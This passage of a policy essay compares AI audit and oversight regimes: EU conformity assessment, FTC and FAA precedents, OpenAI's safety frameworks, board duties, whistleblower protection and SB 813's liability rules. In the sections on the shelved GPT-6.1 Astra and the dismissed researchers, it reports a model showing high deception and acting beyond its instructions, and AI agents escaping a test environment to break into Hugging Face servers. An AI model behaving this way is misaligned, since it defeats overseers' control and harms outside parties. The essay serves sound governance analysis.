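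Outside bodies are mainly involved in two situations. A company that makes certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, needs a "notified body" unless it has fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through those products' existing procedures, which often require one too. A notified body is usually a private certifier that a national authority has approved. The company chooses and pays it, but the notified body can refuse a certificate, and the company can't legally sell the product without one. This gives the notified body more direct power over a product than an American IVO would have.

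A company that follows a "harmonised" European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this status. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the AI standards, which was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. There is therefore no track record yet to show whether companies assess their own AI systems honestly.

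Under the EU AI Act, national market surveillance authorities are supposed to catch companies that break its rules for high-risk AI systems. They can demand documents, training data and in some cases source code, and can order a company to fix or withdraw a system. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Self-assessment depends heavily on these authorities looking for violations, which New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly failed to do under Local Law 144.

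Software that its maker intends for diagnosing patients is generally a medical device, and a notified body usually has to assess it. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is not a medical device because of its stated purpose, even though people like Scott Winters ask it about their symptoms.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Most leading developers, though not Meta, have signed a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test them for systemic risks (large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons). They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a company that doesn't want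 an evaluator has little reason to search hard.

Signatories report the results to the European Commission's AI Office. The evaluators can't block a release, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers, fine them, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

| System | Who chooses and pays | Standard | Who sees the report | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
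| White House accord | The company | Largely up to the company | No public rule | No legal penalty |
| Illinois audit | The company | The company's own framework | State officials and the public, with redactions | The state can seek penalties for breaches |
| FRONTIER Act IVO | The company, from a licensed list | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The Under Secretary in full; the public with redactions | Corrective action; an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
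| EU self-assessment | No outside auditor | The AI Act's requirements | Authorities on request | The company must fix the problem before sale |
| EU notified body | The company, from an approved list | The AI Act or product law | The company and authorities | No certificate, so no legal sale |
| EU Code of Practice | The company | Systemic risk, under the Code | The AI Office | The Commission can order changes or fine the developer |

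### Facebook's privacy assessments

American regulators have already relied on private assessors to supervise a large technology company, with poor results. In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required Facebook to hire an independent professional to assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the accounting firm PwC.

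PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data that an app had collected from millions of Facebook users. Journalists and a whistleblower revealed the full scale of this to the public in 2018.

PwC had to judge whether Facebook's programme, which Facebook had largely designed itself, met the terms of the FTC's order. An assessor can find that the controls in such a programme work as described even if they do little to stop an app developer from passing on data. The FTC could read PwC's assessments, but they gave it little reason to investigate.

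The order was more useful to the FTC than the assessments, because it allowed the agency to seek large penalties when it concluded that Facebook had violated the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019. The new settlement gave the FTC power to approve and remove the assessor. It also required assessors to gather and test evidence themselves instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers told them. Both changes address weaknesses that AI audits also have.

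### Boeing's delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further than using outside auditors. It let employees paid by Boeing approve parts of Boeing's aircraft on the agency's behalf.

Boeing had equipped the 737 MAX with MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' input. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it act at lower speeds, but key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered the software repeatedly, and two planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

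A congressional investigation in 2020 found that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had known about safety-related problems but not passed them on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and strengthening the rules against interfering with their work.

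Boeing's employees were much less independent than a third-party auditor would be, so the case is better evidence about delegation than about audits. It doesn't show that delegation always fails, since American airlines had an excellent safety record during the decade before the crashes, when the FAA also delegated a great deal. The FAA had the power to keep the plane on the ground, but that power was useless while the officials who held it didn't know what had changed. An AI regulator that relies on private verifiers would need enough experts of its own to notice when a report leaves something out.

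### Enforcement without an audit

Eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws without waiting for an audit. In most states, attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, and these laws often let them seek a penalty for each violation without proving exactly how much each user lost.

This kind of enforcement covers harms that mostly fall outside the frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Dangerous medical advice to individual patients would not normally meet that definition, however many patients received it. An IVO could therefore meet all the bill's requirements without examining the kind of conversation that Winters complains about.

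Even the July version of the bill would have left states free to enforce generally applicable laws and to protect children, so it would probably not have blocked suits like these. Courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law. State lawyers have to work out what the company knew, and good audit reports would make that easier, especially if they showed that managers had heard about a problem before the public did.

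### Who should assess AI models, and who can stop a release?

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power to attach to an assessment. Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, the evaluator of a new model could not block its release. Anthropic has proposed a system, modelled on aviation, that would let the government block a release.

There are good arguments for OpenAI's position. Tests of AI models are unreliable, so a regulator with a veto would sometimes block a safe and useful product. Officials might also use the power to punish a company they dislike. Under the FRONTIER Act, ordinary courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except in constitutional challenges, so a hostile Secretary could stop a model for weeks on weak evidence.

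If the evaluator can't block a release, the company needs another reason to take a bad result seriously. OpenAI's blueprint relies partly on liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbor (a rule that would shield companies from lawsuits). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for stating this as a single principle without turning it into a workable standard. Anthropic's approach seems better for harms too large for any company to pay for, and Gujarat's experience suggests that the power to shut a business down changes its conduct.

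The veto can be limited to emergencies. The FRONTIER Act allows companies to release models by default and lets the government intervene when the risk is catastrophic and imminent. This would limit the damage from false alarms, but the government would have to recognise the danger in time. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before any advanced model's release, according to Hashim and colleagues. The government wouldn't have to spot an emergency, but an understaffed agency would either delay safe products or approve dangerous ones without looking closely.

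Capacity is a problem for OpenAI's plan too, because the plan depends on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the plan will be effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would leave most assessments to private verifiers. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. The usual argument for private auditors is that governments can't hire enough experts. This argument is strong in aviation, where the FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and cost $1.8 billion a year.

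The argument is weaker for frontier AI because there are so few companies to examine. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private audit industry. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on developers for their income, and they could use classified information about weapons. But governments would have to compete with AI companies' salaries to hire them, and a president who wanted faster AI development could tell them to be lenient.

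Private verifiers would still face some of that political pressure, since the same government would license them. For the few largest developers, government testing of the most dangerous capabilities seems like the better choice if Congress will pay for it. Private auditors could still do the more routine checks of whether companies follow their own procedures, and the government could repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests.

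## What must happen inside a company for outside checks to work?

Auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures only if the company keeps records, hands them over and lets its staff answer questions. Scott Winters alleges that OpenAI's executives and engineers bypassed testing protocols to release the model he used. If so, some of the most useful test results may not exist, and even an auditor entitled to see every document couldn't find them. If the tests took place but someone left the results out of the files, the auditor would depend on an employee to mention them, as the FAA depended on Boeing's employees.

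### The three lines model

Banks have long divided responsibility for risk among three groups of staff, an arrangement known as the "three lines" model. Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) adapts it for AI developers. The first line is the research and product teams, who create the risks and have to manage them from day to day. The second line is specialists in risk, safety, law and compliance, who advise those teams and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether everyone else's controls work and report to the board of directors rather than to the managers they are checking.

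At a company making a medical chatbot, the product team would test long conversations about symptoms. Risk specialists would decide how much testing was enough and object if the launch date left no time for it. Internal auditors would check that the tests took place and that the objections reached whoever approved the launch, without repeating the tests themselves. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that such auditors would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and that whistleblowers could take concerns to them. An outside auditor could also re-check a sample of the internal auditors' work instead of starting from nothing.

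In 2013, after the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security, partly because the staff who earned the revenue had more status than the staff who checked them. A safety team at an AI company racing its competitors could easily have the same problem.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice nevertheless commit to something close to Schuett's model. They agree to have someone, such as a head of internal audit, give the board assurance about how the company manages systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to meet the Californian and European rules, mentions legal and compliance reviews but no internal audit team for these risks. OpenAI may still have one, since the document is only a public summary.

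### Internal audits of AI systems

The idea of a full internal audit for AI comes largely from Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google, and they borrowed methods from aerospace, finance and medical devices. One of their imaginary examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. A team separate from the engineers would audit it in five steps before launch:

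1. **Scoping.** The auditors work out what the product is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's ethical principles apply.
2. **Mapping.** They identify everyone involved in building it, interview them, and start a list of the ways it could fail.
3. **Collecting documents.** They gather records of the training data and of how well the model works for different groups of people. If a record is missing, that is already a useful finding.
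4. **Testing.** They try to make the product fail, for example by checking whether it misses smiles on darker faces, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers, and file the whole history of the design.

The file would be very useful to a later outside auditor or court because it would record what the company knew before launch. But the company chooses the principles and can keep the results secret, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors may share their employer's biases.

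Internal critics can also lose their jobs. Two of the co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's ethical AI team until Gebru's employment ended in December 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Both women's work included criticising Google's technology, though neither dispute concerned an internal audit.

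### What a safety framework commits a company to

The most advanced developers now organise much of this work around a published safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for frontier AI. All nine include such a framework, along with risk assessment, mitigation and some form of publication.

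Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests on each new frontier model and report the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in an area such as biological weapons or hacking. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough. Models rated High need adequate safeguards before deployment, and those rated Critical also need them during development.

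The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision. A committee of the non-profit foundation's board ranks above the leadership and can require measures to reduce risk, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring.

Some of the promises in OpenAI's two frameworks are much easier to audit than others:

| OpenAI's promise | What an auditor could check |
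|---|---|
| To assess its governance framework at least every 12 months | Whether it did so on time |
| To publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The dates, and whether the published reasons match internal discussions |
| Not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable levels" | Whether staff recorded a judgement and its reasons; OpenAI largely decides what is acceptable |
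| To relax safeguards in response to a less careful rival only under set conditions | Whether OpenAI confirmed the rival's conduct, announced the change and kept stronger safeguards than the rival |
| That it "may" ask outside experts for their views | Almost nothing, because OpenAI complies whether it asks them or not |

An auditor can also assess how good the framework is. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which Schuett co-wrote, offers criteria for grading a framework from A to F and suggests audits as one way to apply them.

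Frameworks also go out of date. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to revise the document before any model reached the Critical level. But it was still preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By then, OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning training run while it strengthened its safeguards. An outside auditor that year would have had to decide whether to judge the company by the old rules or by the emergency measures replacing them.

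### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

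This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, even when the company loses sales, but weaker evidence that the published framework works. Deception was not one of the areas that triggered safeguards under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, and in the *Frontier Governance Framework* OpenAI describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as "exploratory". The decision seems to have depended on the managers' judgement, and others might have released the same model without clearly breaking a written rule.

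Outsiders also can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether earlier models did much better on the same tests. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Three days later, the same newspaper reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a serious incident, disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

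OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

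The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said they feared OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors.

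Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this on the public evidence. The company needs rules on confidential information, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel investigation. But employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible, and the evaluators wouldn't know they were getting less information.

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had already questioned METR's access in a September letter, asking OpenAI why it had given METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, data from only a limited period, and whether it had refused any of their requests.

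In November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations in a pilot, despite earlier fears that the two would stop working together. The pilot, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes procedures for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

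Financial auditors have more protection, because American securities rules forbid the directors and officers of public companies to coerce or mislead them. AI companies could adopt a similar rule voluntarily. They could also agree in writing with each evaluator on what staff may share, and ask a board committee to review any dismissal of an evaluator's main contact. A company could still dismiss someone who had really leaked secrets.

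### When directors have to pay attention to safety

Directors can be sued if they ignore the safety of their company's products, but only in extreme cases. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, directors' duty of oversight comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company's illegal payments to doctors. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, or if they knowingly ignore warnings from that system. Carelessness is not enough, and judges dismiss most of these claims early.

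*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made directors' duty of oversight more demanding at companies whose business depends on controlling one serious danger. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Its managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject. The directors argued that the company had safety manuals and commissioned occasional audits. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the case proceed, because food safety was "mission critical" and the directors had allegedly made no effort to monitor it themselves. Commissioning an audit therefore won't protect directors if nobody reports the results to them.

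A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and, according to the shareholders, treated the first 737 MAX crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million. Because shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, the directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing and not to the victims' families.

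The argument that AI safety is also mission critical is strong for a company that sells little except AI models, and weaker for one like Google with many other businesses. Even if a court accepts that argument, a claim against the directors may fail. In 2022 a Delaware judge accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for the software company SolarWinds, whose customers had suffered a cyberattack, but dismissed the claim, partly because the directors had not allowed the company to break any law. Courts are much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk.

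The new frontier laws reduce this obstacle. A developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law in California, so a board that never asks about compliance is in a worse position than SolarWinds's directors were. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face are also warnings that directors would struggle to justify ignoring. OpenAI sends material changes to its framework to a board committee, but under *Marchand* it matters more whether directors regularly hear about failed tests and incidents.

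Shareholders are an unreliable source of pressure, though. They profit when a risky launch succeeds, and Winters could not bring this kind of suit unless he owned shares.

### Whistleblower protection in three states

If the board hears nothing, an employee may be the only person who can tell outsiders. The three state frontier laws treat that employee differently, as DLA Piper notes:

| State | Whistleblower protection in the frontier law | Law takes effect |
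|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, for staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | January 1, 2026 |
| Illinois | Yes, adopted from California | January 1, 2027 |
| New York | None | January 1, 2027 |

California's law protects these employees if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and tell their directors about the reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

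New York's general labour law already protects workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public safety, so the state's omission matters less than it seems. But that labour law doesn't require AI companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

California's list of recipients does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who told METR more than the company allowed could not rely on this protection. Legislators who require audits should also protect staff who answer the auditor's questions truthfully. Illinois has until 2028, when its audits of compliance and internal controls begin, to do this.

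### Is internal governance only self-regulation?

Critics have good reasons to distrust all of these arrangements. In a 2024 open letter, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Companies can also rewrite their frameworks when these become inconvenient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, praised the framework's clearer structure but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because its safeguards sections did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

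The law can turn a company's voluntary promise into a duty. State frontier AI laws do this by penalising developers that break their own frameworks. This is no longer pure self-regulation, although the company still decides most of what it promises.

California could, for example, penalise OpenAI for skipping its annual assessment. But if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, the state would have struggled to prove a breach, because the published framework had no firm limit on deception.

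OpenAI has suggested part of a solution. On the day the company confirmed that it had shelved the model, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration for now. If legislators required safety cases and set the minimum that each had to prove, auditors could test the company's reasoning against a standard it had not written.

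## Should a passed audit protect a company from lawsuits?

A company that invites auditors in risks having its faults put on record. Some legislators want to reward companies that take this risk and pass, by making it harder for injured people to sue them. Supporters expect this to encourage more companies to volunteer for audits, while opponents expect companies to take less care once they are certified.

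Either could happen. Much depends on how strong the protection is and what the auditors check.

### How much an audit could count for in court

| Legal effect | What it would mean for a patient suing a chatbot's maker | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The jury never hears about the audit | Pennsylvania's product defect cases |
| Evidence of care | The jury weighs the audit with everything else | Most American negligence cases |
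| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the company was careful unless the patient shows otherwise | Texas law on products that meet federal safety standards |
| Affirmative defence | The company wins if it proves it met the conditions, even if it was careless | Ohio's law on data breaches |
| Immunity | The patient has no claim, with narrow exceptions | Michigan's former law on approved drugs |
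| Preemption | Federal law blocks the patient's claim under state law | High-risk medical devices that the FDA has approved |

Pennsylvania excludes this kind of evidence because strict liability concerns the product, not the maker's conduct. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), its Supreme Court upheld a ruling that stopped a scaffold maker from telling the jury that its design met industry standards. California sometimes allows it. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), its Supreme Court let Toyota show that other companies' pickup trucks also lacked a safety feature, because this could help the jury weigh the design's risks and benefits.

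In negligence cases, American courts usually treat compliance with a standard as evidence of care but not as proof. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, if every AI auditor tested only short medical questions, a jury could still decide that a careful company would have tested the months-long conversations that Scott Winters describes.

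Courts generally treat government safety rules the same way, as a minimum that a careful company might need to exceed. Legislatures can change this. Under Texas law, courts presume that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met the mandatory federal standards for the risk that caused the injury. The injured person can overcome the presumption by showing that the standards were inadequate or that the company withheld information from the government.

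The Texas rule applies only if the standard covered the risk blamed for the harm. In *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), an airbag failed to open, and the family blamed a faulty electrical connector. The car met the federal standard for protecting people in crashes, but the Texas Supreme Court refused to apply the presumption because that standard did not govern the risk of a bad connector.

An affirmative defence is stronger. The company has to raise it and prove that it met the conditions, but if it does, it wins even if the injured person has proved carelessness. Since 2018, Ohio has offered one to businesses that suffer a data breach, provided they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework. Other states have adopted versions of the idea, and their number is growing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure*. Connecticut's version protects a business only from punitive damages,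 so customers can still recover their actual losses.

Immunity goes further by removing the claim itself. From 1996, Michigan barred nearly all product liability claims over FDA-approved drugs, unless the maker had misled or bribed the agency. It repealed the rule in 2023. Congress limited lawsuits over childhood vaccines in 1986, but it also set up a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault.

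Preemption can have the same result as immunity, and two Supreme Court cases involving the device maker Medtronic show that preemption can depend on how thoroughly the government reviewed the product. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a pacemaker that the FDA had allowed onto the market as substantially equivalent to an older device. Such reviews took about 20 hours on average, and the Court let the claims go ahead. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that had burst during heart treatment. The FDA had given it full premarket approval, a process that took about 1,200 hours on average, and the Court held that federal law blocked the patient's claims. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements.

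The Court was interpreting a statute about medical devices, so neither case applies directly to AI. But the distinction is sensible, because a public agency's detailed examination of a particular product is a much better reason to keep a case from a jury than a quick comparison with something already on sale. An audit of a chatbot company's procedures doesn't closely resemble either, since the auditor might never examine the chatbot.

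The "presumption of conformity" in European law differs from the Texas rule. It helps a company that follows harmonised standards to satisfy regulators, but a court hearing an injury claim does not have to presume that the product is safe. Under the new Product Liability Directive, the court considers the relevant safety requirements, but compliance is a complete defence only if the law itself compelled the defect, so following a voluntary standard is not enough.

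### How California's SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813 started near the strong end of this scale and became law near the weak end. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive texts:

| Version | What certification or an audit would do in court | Whom it would help |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Provide an affirmative defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct | Anyone sued over a certified system |
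| May 2025 | Create a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The developer |
| January 2026 | Nothing specified | Nobody in particular |
| Signed in September 2026 | Count as relevant but not conclusive | Potentially either side |

Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, and Fathom, which also supports the federal FRONTIER Act, sponsored it. Under the 2025 versions, California's attorney general would have designated private certifiers called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Developers could have voluntarily sought certification for a model or application.

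The law firm Pillsbury called the first version's defence a "certification shield". Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), described it as near-total immunity. Their example was a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer unless they could prove intentional misconduct.

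The committee's staff also argued that, because only intentional misconduct would defeat the defence, a company that used a certified system would have a reason not to look for dangers in it. They expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, and the evidence from Gujarat and from website seals suggests that they were right to worry.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing such claims, argued that the shield was unnecessary because a company could already tell a court that it had met a good certifier's standards, and the court could decide whether that was enough. These lawyers have a financial interest in keeping lawsuits available, but their description of negligence law is accurate. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute objected that a developer could recklessly cut corners and still keep the defence. It preferred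 regulating AI companies like other makers of dangerous products.

Business groups opposed the bill too, although their members stood to gain from the protection. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and TechNet, a technology trade association, feared that the certifiers would underrepresent industry's views.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, limited to developers. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an injured person could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". The committee warned that the change might make cases more complex, which would cost the courts about $10,500 a day in staff time.

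This was a much larger concession than it might appear. California recognises some presumptions that shift the burden of proof, and others that disappear once the other side produces enough contrary evidence. SB 813's wording looks more like the second type. The injured person in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so such a presumption would mainly have helped developers get weak cases dismissed before trial. It also wouldn't have been a defence to a product defect claim.

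Even this weaker protection was gone by January 2026. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) gives no reason for the change, but dropping the protection probably helped the bill to pass. That document still listed the Consumer Attorneys and the Children's Advocacy Institute as opponents, while the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), from July, listed only business groups.

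Fathom had wanted to keep some kind of reward. In *Bill spotlight*, its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a refined bill would change the type of legal protection companies got. Fathom also had a direct interest in the scheme, because it had told the Judiciary Committee it was one of a handful of organisations qualified to become a certifier. TechNet complained in January that the new text lacked clear incentives. This was a fair criticism of a voluntary scheme, but an odd one from a group that had opposed the version with a large incentive.

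Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The same day he signed AB 1405, which requires a state register of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 does not require any company to hire a private verifier, which the final law calls an IVO. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the state's Government Operations Agency then has until January 2028 to set the rules for designating IVOs.

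The final law has one clause on how an audit counts in a lawsuit over harm. The fact that an auditor carried out an audit in line with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A jury can therefore usually hear about the audit but doesn't have to accept that the company was careful. The clause doesn't mention whether the company passed the audit.

Two late changes may make the clause less useful to companies. An earlier draft defined a covered audit as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final definition covers the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit could qualify without showing much about a chatbot's medical advice. Legislators also removed a commission that would have written standards for assessing AI systems.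 The agency now has to identify existing standards only when it decides who qualifies as an IVO, so courts may have to work out which audits the clause covers.

The law also states that a company isn't liable "solely" because it failed to meet a standard under the scheme, but the software trade association BSA objected in August that the bill risked creating an expectation that companies should use a state-designated IVO. Such an expectation could arise because a jury might wonder why a company had refused an available check. Companies would then have a reason to join the scheme even without a legal shield.

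### What other legislators have offered

Ohio's HB 628 would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of developers who complete verification by an IVO, a bargain that California abandoned. According to Citizen Portal, a supporter named Wilson told legislators that schools and healthcare providers might prefer vendors with an IVO's mark. That preference would give developers a commercial reason to seek verification even without the presumption. Wilson compared the scheme to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on many electrical products. But that mark became common without general legal protection for the products that carry it, so the comparison doesn't show that AI companies need such protection.

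The federal RISE Act would offer much stronger protection without requiring an audit. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025, and Congress has not passed it. A developer would be immune from civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used its product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish and keep current documents describing the model, its instructions and its known limitations. The developer would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or committed fraud.

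The argument for the RISE Act is that a doctor who knows a tool's weaknesses can catch its errors, and the patient can still sue the doctor. That argument is reasonable if the doctor has time to check and the published documents are accurate, but the Act wouldn't require anyone independent to verify the documents. The immunity wouldn't apply to a case like Winters's, because he consulted the chatbot himself.

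An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers from claims over catastrophic harms on similarly easy terms. They would have had to publish safety and transparency reports and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). A developer that was careless but not reckless could have qualified by publishing a bad safety plan. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the requirements were a very low bar and the bill was unlikely to pass.

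OpenAI supported that bill in April 2026. In June, it rejected blanket safe harbors in its federal blueprint, which looks like a different position, although the word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protection. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a workable law would have to specify whether compliance is a safe harbor or merely evidence of care. In September, OpenAI supported the final version of SB 813, so it doesn't seem to make its support for audits conditional on legal protection.

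Some state laws reward companies for following a named risk framework, but the rewards can be limited. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 lets a company avoid liability for certain violations if it discovers them through an internal review and substantially follows the AI framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a similar framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence protects the company from state penalties under it. An injured person can still bring an ordinary negligence or product defect claim.

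Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered something similar for discrimination by high-risk systems. It would have presumed that companies meeting its requirements had used reasonable care, and it would have given a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The state postponed the Act and then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, which dropped the duty of care and the related protections. A company that obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to use that defence would no longer have that reason to keep it.

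### When protection makes companies more or less careful

Take the earlier example of a company with a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, which a $2 million precaution would cut to 0.5%. The company can pay in full, is strictly liable and always loses in court. Now suppose that a certificate removes 80% of its expected liability, and ignore the cost of the audit:

| Legal rule | Company's cheapest choice | Its yearly cost | Expected harm | Harm the victims pay for |
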